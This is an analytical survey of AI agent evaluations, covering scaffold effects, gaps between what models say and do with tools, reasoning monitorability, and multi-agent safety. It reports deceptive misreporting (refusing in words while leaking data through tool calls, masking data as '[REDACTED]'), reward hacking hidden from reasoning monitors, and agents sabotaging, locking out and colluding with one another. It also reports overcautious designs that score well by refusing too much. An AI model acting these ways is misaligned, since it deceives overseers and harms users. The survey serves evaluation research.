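METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It mostly uses two scaffolds of its own: a simple version of ReAct, and Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Sceptics suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better because their developers put so much work into them.

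METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between scaffolds when it compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

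One likely reason is that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR also notes that its versions of the two products were rough and that it tested GPT-5 rather than the variant tuned for Codex.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a set of programming tasks. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another.

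In December 2025 the leaderboard's team reported a larger surprise in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It had just published a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, its own specialised scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%. Older models responded differently:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
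| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 looks more capable than its successor, Opus 4.5, in CORE-Agent, but far less capable in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors then raised Opus 4.5's score to 95%. An evaluator who had treated its original score of 42% as the upper limit of its ability would have been wrong within about a week.

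The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. METR's result fits the second explanation somewhat better, because Opus 4.5 did just as well in a plain loop as in Claude Code on METR's tasks. But METR used different tasks, so this is far from settled. If the second explanation is right, evaluators could learn more from trying one very simple scaffold than from adding features to an elaborate one.

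Scaffolds can also distort capability scores for reasons unrelated to capability. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a customer-service scaffold because its built-in examples included items from the benchmark. On another benchmark, the test instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent found nothing, while the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and flag it as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and lost marks for it.

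### When the scaffold seems not to matter

The scaffold's reported effects on coding tests have often been large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. According to *Mingbird* (2026), Starace found differences of up to 28 points for the same model on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

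*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and cut off the agents' internet access. It found that, for models with public weights, the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. Some of the earlier gap between scaffolds may have come from faulty tasks, or from scaffolds that made it easier to look up solutions. When internet access was allowed, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the repository the task came from in 25 of 642 runs. However, the leading systems now solve almost all the repaired tasks, so a better scaffold can raise scores only slightly.

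A model may get the same score in two scaffolds but succeed on different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared scaffolds from the models' own developers with Inspect, a general-purpose scaffold, on 570 cases. DeepSeek did 4.4 points better in its own scaffold and GLM 6.8 points worse, while Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. But Qwen's results differed on 134 cases, with 75 successes only in its own scaffold and 59 only in Inspect. Gringras found the same pattern in the control questions about AI, where map-reduce changed the result on 30.9% of items but the average by only 0.8 points. A company that wants to know whether its agent still handles a particular dangerous case therefore needs the results for each item.

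Some disagreement is due to chance, and few studies measure how much. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the largest difference between scaffolds was 4 tasks out of 15, but rerunning one model in the same scaffold changed its score by 2 tasks. Small benchmarks are just as unreliable for showing that a scaffold makes no difference. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, so one task changes the score by 2.2 points, which is more than Gringras's equivalence margin. METR set no such margin, and its result is stronger evidence against a dramatic advantage for the commercial agents than against a modest one.

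## Controlled experiments: tests that only read text

Gringras's tests all end with text, such as a letter, an explanation or a refusal. When a system can also act, evaluators have to decide whether to score what it writes, what it does, or what has changed by the end.

Suppose a passenger on an airline's cheapest fare asks the booking assistant for a free move to a seat with extra legroom, which the airline's rules forbid. The assistant sends the booking system a request to move the passenger to seat 14C. A second later, it apologises and tells the passenger that this fare doesn't allow seat changes.

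If evaluators score the reply, they will mark this run as safe. If they score tool calls, they will find the forbidden request in the log and mark the run as unsafe. If they score the state of the environment, they will check the passenger's seat in the database, and the result will depend on whether the booking system accepted the request.

| What the assistant does | Reply | Tool call | Final state |
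|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and sends no request | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Declines but sends a request, which succeeds | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Declines but sends a request, which the booking system rejects | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Agrees but sends no request | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

The final state is usually closest to what the airline cares about, but checking only the final state misses some harms. If the assistant looks up another passenger's passport number, the database doesn't change. A tool-call score would catch the lookup if someone had written a rule against it, but it would miss harm that comes from a series of individually permitted calls. The reply also matters, because a customer who is told a refund is coming will rely on that.

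### Safe in chat, unsafe in action

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that safety training on chat-like prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. The chat tests resembled the training, so they covered the setting where the training had worked.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites Kumar and colleagues' earlier test of a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. The agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people rewrote the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. The rewriting may explain part of the difference.

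To find out whether a model refuses and takes the forbidden action at the same time, evaluators have to check for both in each run. Comparing chat runs with agent runs can't show this, and neither can separate averages from the same runs. If an agent refuses in 40% of runs and takes the forbidden action in 50%, it could do both in anywhere from 0% to 40% of runs.

### Scoring the reply and the tool call together

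Cartagena and Teixeira did this with six models in February 2026. They wrote scenarios for six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records containing personal data. Seven scenarios per field contained a forbidden request, and five of those used a trick to get around the model's safety training. Two more contained a permitted request, as a control.

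Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The first was neutral and told the model to use its tools to help the user. The second added a reminder to check that each action was authorised, and the third encouraged the model to call tools first and use all of them. With rewordings, repetitions and different levels of enforcement, this produced 17,420 usable runs.

A run counted as safe in text if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the personal data. It counted as safe in action if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. A "gap" was a run that was safe in text but not in action. The table shows the results for the forbidden requests, as percentages of about 750 runs per model and prompt.

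| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | With reminder | With encouragement | Gap: neutral | With reminder | With encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

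Every model sometimes refused in words and acted anyway. Even with the reminder, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. A low gap rate isn't necessarily good, since a model that never refuses has a gap rate of zero.

For a reader who has only the replies, the more useful number is the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call. Under the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. A text-only test would have scored it 35% safe, although it avoided forbidden calls in only 16% of runs. The test would also have missed roughly 65 safe runs, in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call but didn't clearly refuse either. For Claude with the reminder, only 1% of refusals came with a forbidden call, so its replies would have been a fairly good guide to its actions.

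An ordinary deployment could include something like the encouraging prompt. For example, an airline might well tell its assistant to look things up before answering so that it doesn't invent flight times. That sort of instruction cut GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 16%, and a developer who had tested only the neutral prompt would have missed the drop.

### What the gap might mean

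Some of these runs may be less alarming than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last reply, after the tool calls had finished. A model might have fetched a record, identified it as sensitive and then refused to pass it on. That is better than handing it over, though in a hospital the lookup could already break the rules. Similarly, if a model has already made a payment, apologizing in the last reply doesn't reverse it.

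In some other runs, which are harder to excuse, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real values, such as social security numbers and dates of birth, into the arguments of a tool call. Anyone who read only the reply would have thought the model was protecting the data.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the words. They present this as a hypothesis because they observed only behaviour. The separation can't be complete, because the written reminder raised the share of runs without a forbidden call in every model, by 15 to 42 percentage points. But the reminder explicitly mentioned tools, which a general instruction to be safe might not.

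The six models are also old by the standards of the field, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which could do better or worse on this measure. Testing it would be quick and cheap, since the original experiment took two days and cost about $120 in fees to model providers. Developers could publish the gap rate with every release, under at least a neutral and an encouraging prompt.

### When doing nothing counts as safe

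A tool-call score also has a weakness, because an agent that never uses its tools gets a perfect score. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of the runs with forbidden requests, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models look similar, with 11% to 24% of each model's runs free of forbidden calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from following the rules better. This seems hasty, because calling no tool is often the right response to a forbidden request, and the restricted comparison excludes those successes. Claude also made no forbidden calls in 648 control runs, but a model that ignored its tools would have done the same. Counting how many permitted requests each model completed would be a better check.

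DeepSeek's results support their caution more clearly. Encouragement to use tools raised its share of runs without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, while the share fell for the other five models. For unknown reasons, DeepSeek called tools less often when encouraged, an average of 1.8 times per run instead of 3.4. Among the runs in which it used tools, the share without a forbidden call rose only from 14% to 22%.

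The rules that define a forbidden call can also be too broad. In one control scenario, the model only had to check one logging setting. DeepSeek found the setting and then requested the entire configuration, which counted as an attempt to expose secrets. Such calls occurred in 14.2% of DeepSeek's control runs and in at most 4.5% of any other model's. Whether this is a false alarm depends on whether the operator objects to an agent reading far more than it needs.

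### Attempts and outcomes

In a third of the runs, software between the model and the tools blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without this software. The largest change for any model was 4.5 points, which the experiment could not distinguish from chance, but the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about ten points. Under the neutral prompt, however, every model had fewer runs in which it made a forbidden call and its reply contained personal data. The decrease ranged from 6 points (Claude) to 31 points (GLM).

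An evaluator who scored attempts would therefore report that the blocking software had no detectable effect, while one who scored leaks would report a clear improvement, and both would be right. A developer that doesn't know where its model will be deployed probably needs the number of attempts, because the next scaffold may not have blocking software. The airline needs to know the outcome in its own system, with its own permissions enabled.

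The mock tools limit how far these results apply in practice. They gave out everything regardless of what the model requested, they required no passwords or approval, and no action had any consequence. The experiment compares the model's words with the actions it attempted, so it can't show how often real systems would have ended up in a harmful state.

### Agents that use a screen

Many agents now work through a screen, which makes individual actions harder to score. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) describes having Astra redraw a portrait in a browser version of Microsoft Paint by moving the mouse. A log of that run would be mostly pointer movements and clicks. Similarly, if an agent changes a seat by clicking on a seat map, a rule that matches calls to a "change seat" function won't detect it. Flagging the click itself wouldn't work either, because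 the same click in a different place would be harmless.

Evaluators can record the screen and have another model judge the images, which adds that model's mistakes, or they can check the final state. Checking the final state is easier for both the portrait and the seat, since evaluators can look at the finished picture or in the database. But an agent that only opens another passenger's record leaves the database unchanged, so evaluators would also need a log of which records it opened.

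### Tests that read the reasoning

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning as well as its reply. A tool-call log may show that an agent requested a password, but not whether it misread the task or knew the request was forbidden. The reasoning may include that information.

One of Claude's failures in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment shows how useful a model's written reasoning can be. Asked to take on a persona that ignores security rules, Claude wrote that this was an attempt at manipulation and that it should not help bypass security. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would decide what the user could see, and requested four sets of credentials. The controls existed in that run and blocked the requests, but the same calls would have succeeded in the runs without enforcement. Only the reasoning reveals that Claude was relying on a safeguard elsewhere in the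 system.

In a rough classification by keywords, Claude recognized the danger while reasoning in 222 of its 254 failures, so a reader who looked only for signs of caution might have missed the failures. Some evaluators won't have this reasoning to read, since only two of the six models, Claude and DeepSeek, exposed it.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that when a model reasons in human language, safety researchers have an unusual opportunity to check its reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They call this opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. The opportunity depends on the model reasoning in text and on that text reflecting what drives its behaviour.

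The second condition already often fails. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Cartagena and Teixeira cite, models that used a hint to reach an answer mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. A test that relies on written reasoning can therefore miss a lot even when the model writes a long explanation.

### Training that acts on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without changing the model's architecture. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google analysed the run to estimate how that pressure affected reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

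According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

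If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A test that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while silent hacking quadrupled. Reading the reasoning would still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, so it would be wrong to abandon it. But a fall in suspicious reasoning is poor evidence of better behaviour unless the actions also improve.

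Developers may not know how well their models can control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning on request better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring this ability didn't exist yet.

### How much a model can do without writing

Models write out their reasoning partly because they can do only a limited amount of computing in one step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad, where a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. If a harmful plan needs many steps, at least some of it should appear on the scratchpad. This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

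The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to measure the change with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

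In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's report on this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. This weakening affects safeguards as well as tests. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced agent typically monitors another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning.

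Kaplan acknowledges that part of the trend comes from better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover calls on every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning. Pretraining loss would then serve as a warning that tests based on reading the reasoning are about to miss more.

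### Designs that leave less to read

An ordinary language model passes each token through its stack of layers once before producing the next token. A looped model, also called a model with recurrent depth, runs part of the stack several times first. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times does as much sequential work per token as an ordinary model with 100 layers. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, so a person can't read them like a scratchpad. Researchers call this unwritten computation latent reasoning.

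At least one widely used model seems to work partly this way. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique made less of Astra's thinking visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth in part of the model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI released Astra to the public that month.

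The dispute is partly about how many extra passes a model makes. With a few, it resembles a somewhat deeper ordinary model, which would also do some reasoning that nobody could read. A model that could loop without limit might finish a long plan before writing a word. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it.

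Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's later finding about perplexity partly supports this, but the same study also found that architecture had an effect. Astra's jump from 6 minutes to 40 could reflect greater capability, the looped architecture, or both, because Astra is stronger than its predecessors and, by these accounts, looped. A fair comparison would need two models with similar loss, one looped and one not.

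Diffusion language models could also leave less reasoning to read. They don't write from left to right, so they needn't write the reasons before the conclusion. Their intermediate drafts are passages with gaps, which may not show an argument developing. The startup Inception Labs has sold these models since 2025.

Tool calls and final states remain visible in all these designs, so evaluators could still see that the assistant moved the passenger to 14C. Without readable reasoning, it would be harder to tell whether the assistant had misunderstood the fare rules or ignored them, and therefore harder to predict how it would handle refunds.

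In the EU, regulators may at least learn when a developer's tests can no longer use this source of evidence. The 2025 position paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to assess and report how well people can monitor their models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that under the EU's code of practice, developers file this report with the AI Office.

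## Controlled experiments: systems made of several agents

When several agents share a task, one may refuse a harmful request while another carries out part of it, and some may never see the request. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference this makes by giving the same harmful tasks to a single agent and to teams of agents built from the same model.

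### Thirteen ways to build the same system

The tasks came from three benchmarks written for single agents. BrowserART has 100 harmful web tasks, such as phishing and fraud. OS-Harm supplied 44 misuse tasks on a desktop computer, and RedCode-Gen has 160 requests to write malicious software. Each system also attempted 42 to 50 legitimate tasks of a similar kind. The user was malicious throughout, and the agents' prompts contained no safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

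The 13 configurations differed in roles, communication and memory. In many of them, an orchestrator received the user's request and passed work either to one general-purpose executor or to two, three or four specialists. Each specialist had only some of the tools. In a star, all messages went through the orchestrator. In a chain, the agents worked in a fixed order and each received the previous one's output. In a mesh, any agent could hand work to any other. An agent's memory held its private notes alone, its notes and its own earlier reasoning, or the full history of every agent.

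Each run ended in a refusal during planning, a later refusal by an agent doing the work, some harmful action that fell short of the goal, or a completed harmful task. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that systems built on GPT-4o completed.

| Configuration | Browser | Desktop | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
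| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 4.5 | 25.6 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 15.9 | 42.5 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 13.6 | 20.6 |

No communication pattern was safest in every environment. With four specialists, the star was the least safe of the three patterns in browser tasks and the safest in the other two environments. In code generation, one of those two, it still completed nearly twice as many harmful tasks as the single agent.

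The rise from 10% to 38% in browser tasks and the gap between the chain and the star in code generation are far too large to be chance. Many of the smaller differences could be chance, including the mesh's apparent advantage over the single agent in browser tasks. In desktop tasks, for example, the increase from 4.5% to 9.1% is an increase from two tasks to four. Switching from private to shared memory had little effect on GPT-4o. It raised or lowered the model's harmful rate by at most about six points.

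Performance on legitimate tasks did not reveal these problems. In code generation, the single agent solved 58% of the legitimate tasks and the chain 56%, but the chain completed 4.5 times as many harmful ones. Across the 13 configurations, the correlation between legitimate and harmful completion, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.55 in browser tasks and −0.16 in code. A company that chose the configuration that performed best on browser tasks would, if anything, have tended to choose a more dangerous one.

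### Newer models

Hagag and colleagues tested five more models in browser tasks, but tested only two of them on the desktop and one in code generation. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's harmful rate in browser tasks rose from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B's rose from 27% to 42%. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at or below 7% in every configuration, and GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3%. In code generation, GPT-5.4 never completed more than 2 of the 160 harmful tasks. Good safety training seems to protect a model from most of the effect of a bad layout.

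When GPT-5.4's orchestrator handed a detailed plan to one executor, the system completed 3% of the harmful browser tasks and took some harmful action on another 25% without finishing them. The single agent completed none and took harmful action on 3%. An evaluator who counted only finished tasks would have missed most of this increase.

The desktop results show that a system can also fail at a harmful task through incompetence. Working alone, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 refused about equally often (77% and 80%), but GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks and GPT-4o only 4.5%. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the legitimate desktop tasks, so its low harmful completion rate is probably due partly to lack of skill.

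### How much of the goal each agent sees

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how much of the user's goal each agent can see. A specialist in a star receives only the orchestrator's latest instruction, which may look harmless. In a mesh, every agent sees the whole goal and can object. In a chain, each agent sees the previous agent's output. In code generation, the chain's order resembles an ordinary engineering workflow, so a harmful request may look like a routine specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

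This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out others. The star has an orchestrator while the chain and the mesh don't, so changing the layout also changes the number of agents and their prompts. The tools also differ between environments. In a summary of the paper, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues say that they cannot yet isolate the mechanism, and that they had expected the effects to at least go in the same direction across environments.

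The specialists' narrow view can't explain why the orchestrator itself refused less often. The orchestrator sees the user's full request in every star, yet GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful browser requests at the planning stage when it had one executor and only 40% when it had two specialists. Working one step at a time doesn't explain the drop either, because an orchestrator that directed a single executor step by step still refused 82%. Perhaps the wording of the prompt for the orchestrator with two specialists drew its attention to assigning work and away from the purpose of the work.

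In the star, shared memory didn't lower GPT-4o's harmful rate in any of the three environments, even though it showed each specialist what the others had done and thought. This also suggests that visibility isn't the only factor. A cleaner test would show every specialist the user's original request and change nothing else.

The study's main limitation is the age of GPT-4o, the only model tested in all 13 configurations and all three environments with large effects. Hagag and colleagues also did not test the monitors and filters that a careful company would add, or attacks that reach an agent through a web page or another agent. Language models judged the runs. After a first round of corrections, the researchers manually checked 10% of the remaining logs and disagreed with the judge 7% of the time. They fixed the errors they found, but the unchecked logs probably contain more. Those errors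 could account for a gap of a few points, but not one of 28.

### Teams that nobody is trying to misuse

The airline is less worried about a criminal taking over its booking assistant than about an ordinary request going wrong. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to the second risk. It defines an AI organisation as a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. In the main experiments, the user simply asks for a business result.

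In ten of the 12 tasks, a consultancy has to write a proposal, and each task is based on conduct that US federal agencies have acted against. For example, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending and mentions that its most profitable customers often include poorer households and minority communities. In one of the other two tasks, a software team builds a news recommender, and false stories attract more views. In the other, the team builds a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. A grader scored the proposals for business value and for how well they fit Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. For the software, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the system recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

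With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. On the consultancy's ethics scale of 1 to 7, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but the difference was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored the single agent higher on ethics.

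In the bank's case, a single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and suggested fairer loans. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation of agents proposed focusing on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

The transcripts suggest how this happens. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did their tasks. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. On the software team, one agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself. The airline's check on large refunds could fail in the same way, because it also relies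 on a second agent. Shen and colleagues think a reviewer may even make matters worse if each agent assumes that another is looking after ethics, but this is their interpretation of the transcripts and they didn't test it separately.

The organisation's structure mattered less, with hierarchies and flat structures scoring broadly similarly across 90 randomly sampled consultancies of 3 to 16 agents. For a fairer comparison with the organisations, the single agent's prompt listed the same roles and asked it to simulate their discussion, so considering different points of view doesn't by itself produce the gap between them.

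### Does a better model close the gap?

If a newer model raises everyone's ethics score equally, a team will still behave worse than its members' test results suggest. Shen and colleagues separated the two possibilities by fitting an equation to the scores of Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5:

score = β<sub>1</sub>*T* + β<sub>2</sub>*N* + β<sub>3</sub>*TN* + a constant

*T* is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and *N* is 1 for the newer model. The gap between team and single agent is β<sub>1</sub> with the old model and β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>3</sub> with the new one. These are the gaps in ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

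| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The gap almost disappeared in the first two rows. On the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the scores of both single agents and teams by 0.21, so the gap didn't change. A developer who tested only single agents would have correctly concluded that the new model was better, but would still have overestimated the team's score.

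The "can" in the paper's title matters because the result varied by model. Sonnet 4 also had large gaps, but the GPT models mostly didn't. GPT-4.1's single agents already scored low on ethics, so the score had less room to fall. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails, so its organisations did worse at business. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so we can infer little from the size of the gap about a team that does routine work.

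### Agents that get in each other's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents, unlike the members of these organisations, had different goals. Three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

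Every model quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it and began to sabotage them. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. However, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

Anthropic also had three to eight agents with identical costs sell goods, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Like the problem in Agrawal and colleagues' off-switch game, this collusion appears only when agents interact.

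Groups can also fail to use information their members have. In another test, four agents chose between two options. All four had facts that pointed to the wrong option, but the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, while groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. None of these agents misbehaved, but a customer still gets the wrong refund if the airline's payment agent doesn't receive information that another agent has about the ticket.

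The copies often made identical choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch (a separate working copy of the code). This supports the earlier worry that copies of a model will fail on the same requests, but it doesn't measure how often they do. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more.

A model can also do more when its agents work together. In a search for software vulnerabilities, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266, while agents working separately found 21. Part of this gap arose because the team used about four times as many tokens and made roughly half its finds outside the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. Still, they had only 12 finds in common, so a capability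 test that used only separate agents would have missed most of what the team found. Anderson argues that agents in a real attack benefited similarly from exploits that others had posted on a message board.

### Searching for a safe design

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used a program to search for designs that make a system safer and designs that make it less safe. The program tests seven known scaffolds, has a language model combine or alter the best ones, and repeats the cycle for 10 or 20 generations. The model inside the scaffolds was GPT-4o mini, and the safety test used prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

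The safest of the original scaffolds gave safe answers to 40.8% of the prompts. A search for designs that were both capable and safe found two that scored 86.0% and 84.4%. A third design scored highest, at 95.2%, but mostly by refusing too much. It scored 49.6% on a test of helpful answers, compared with 85% or more for the original scaffolds. Without that second test, the search would have ranked this design first.

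The evidence on unsafe designs is weaker. A search that rewarded harmful answers reached 81.6%, compared with 76.8% for the worst original scaffold, and the margins of error overlap. The baseline also differed between experiments. A scaffold that assigns roles to agents was safe 18.0% of the time in one and 53.6% in another, on what should have been the same questions with the scoring reversed, and that difference is much larger than the search's gain. Rosser and Foerster conclude that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model than to strengthen it, but their results are stronger evidence for the safer designs. When the search rewarded only capability, safety hardly changed.

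### Why a critic changed so little

These effects seem hard to reconcile with the results of Gringras, where adding a critic that checks each answer lowered average measured safety by only 0.8 points. Several differences between the experiments probably explain most of the discrepancy.

| Experiment | Task | Who sees the whole task | What counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras, critic | Single questions | Both agents | The answer | −0.8 points safe |
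| Hagag and colleagues, two specialists in a browser | Harmful requests with several steps | The orchestrator | A completed harmful task | GPT-4o: +28 points harmful; GPT-5.4: +1 |
| Shen and colleagues, consultancy | Business proposals | Agents with broad roles | The ethics of the proposal | Opus 4.1: −0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1; Opus 4.5: −0.05 |

The average depends most on the mix of tasks. Only 125 of the 2,617 items in Gringras's study are requests that a model should refuse. Suppose a scaffold raised compliance with those requests by 28 percentage points, the same amount by which two specialists raised GPT-4o's harmful rate in the browser. The average over all items would fall by about 1.3 points, which is within the study's two-point equivalence margin. A near-zero average effect on that mix therefore can't rule out a large effect on harmful requests.

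The critic set-up also gives each agent the whole question, so none has to judge a fragment. Its closest counterpart in the study by Hagag and colleagues is probably the orchestrator with one executor. In browser tasks that layout scored 5% against the single agent's 10%, a difference that could be chance, so the two studies agree fairly well here. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold gives agents fragments and had a much larger effect, though partly because the answer options were missing.

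Harm increased most with GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 changed much less on most tasks. Gringras tested models from early 2026, which may explain some of the stability. Even so, the critic's effect ranged from −3.9 points for GPT-5.2 and Mistral to +3.8 for Llama 4.

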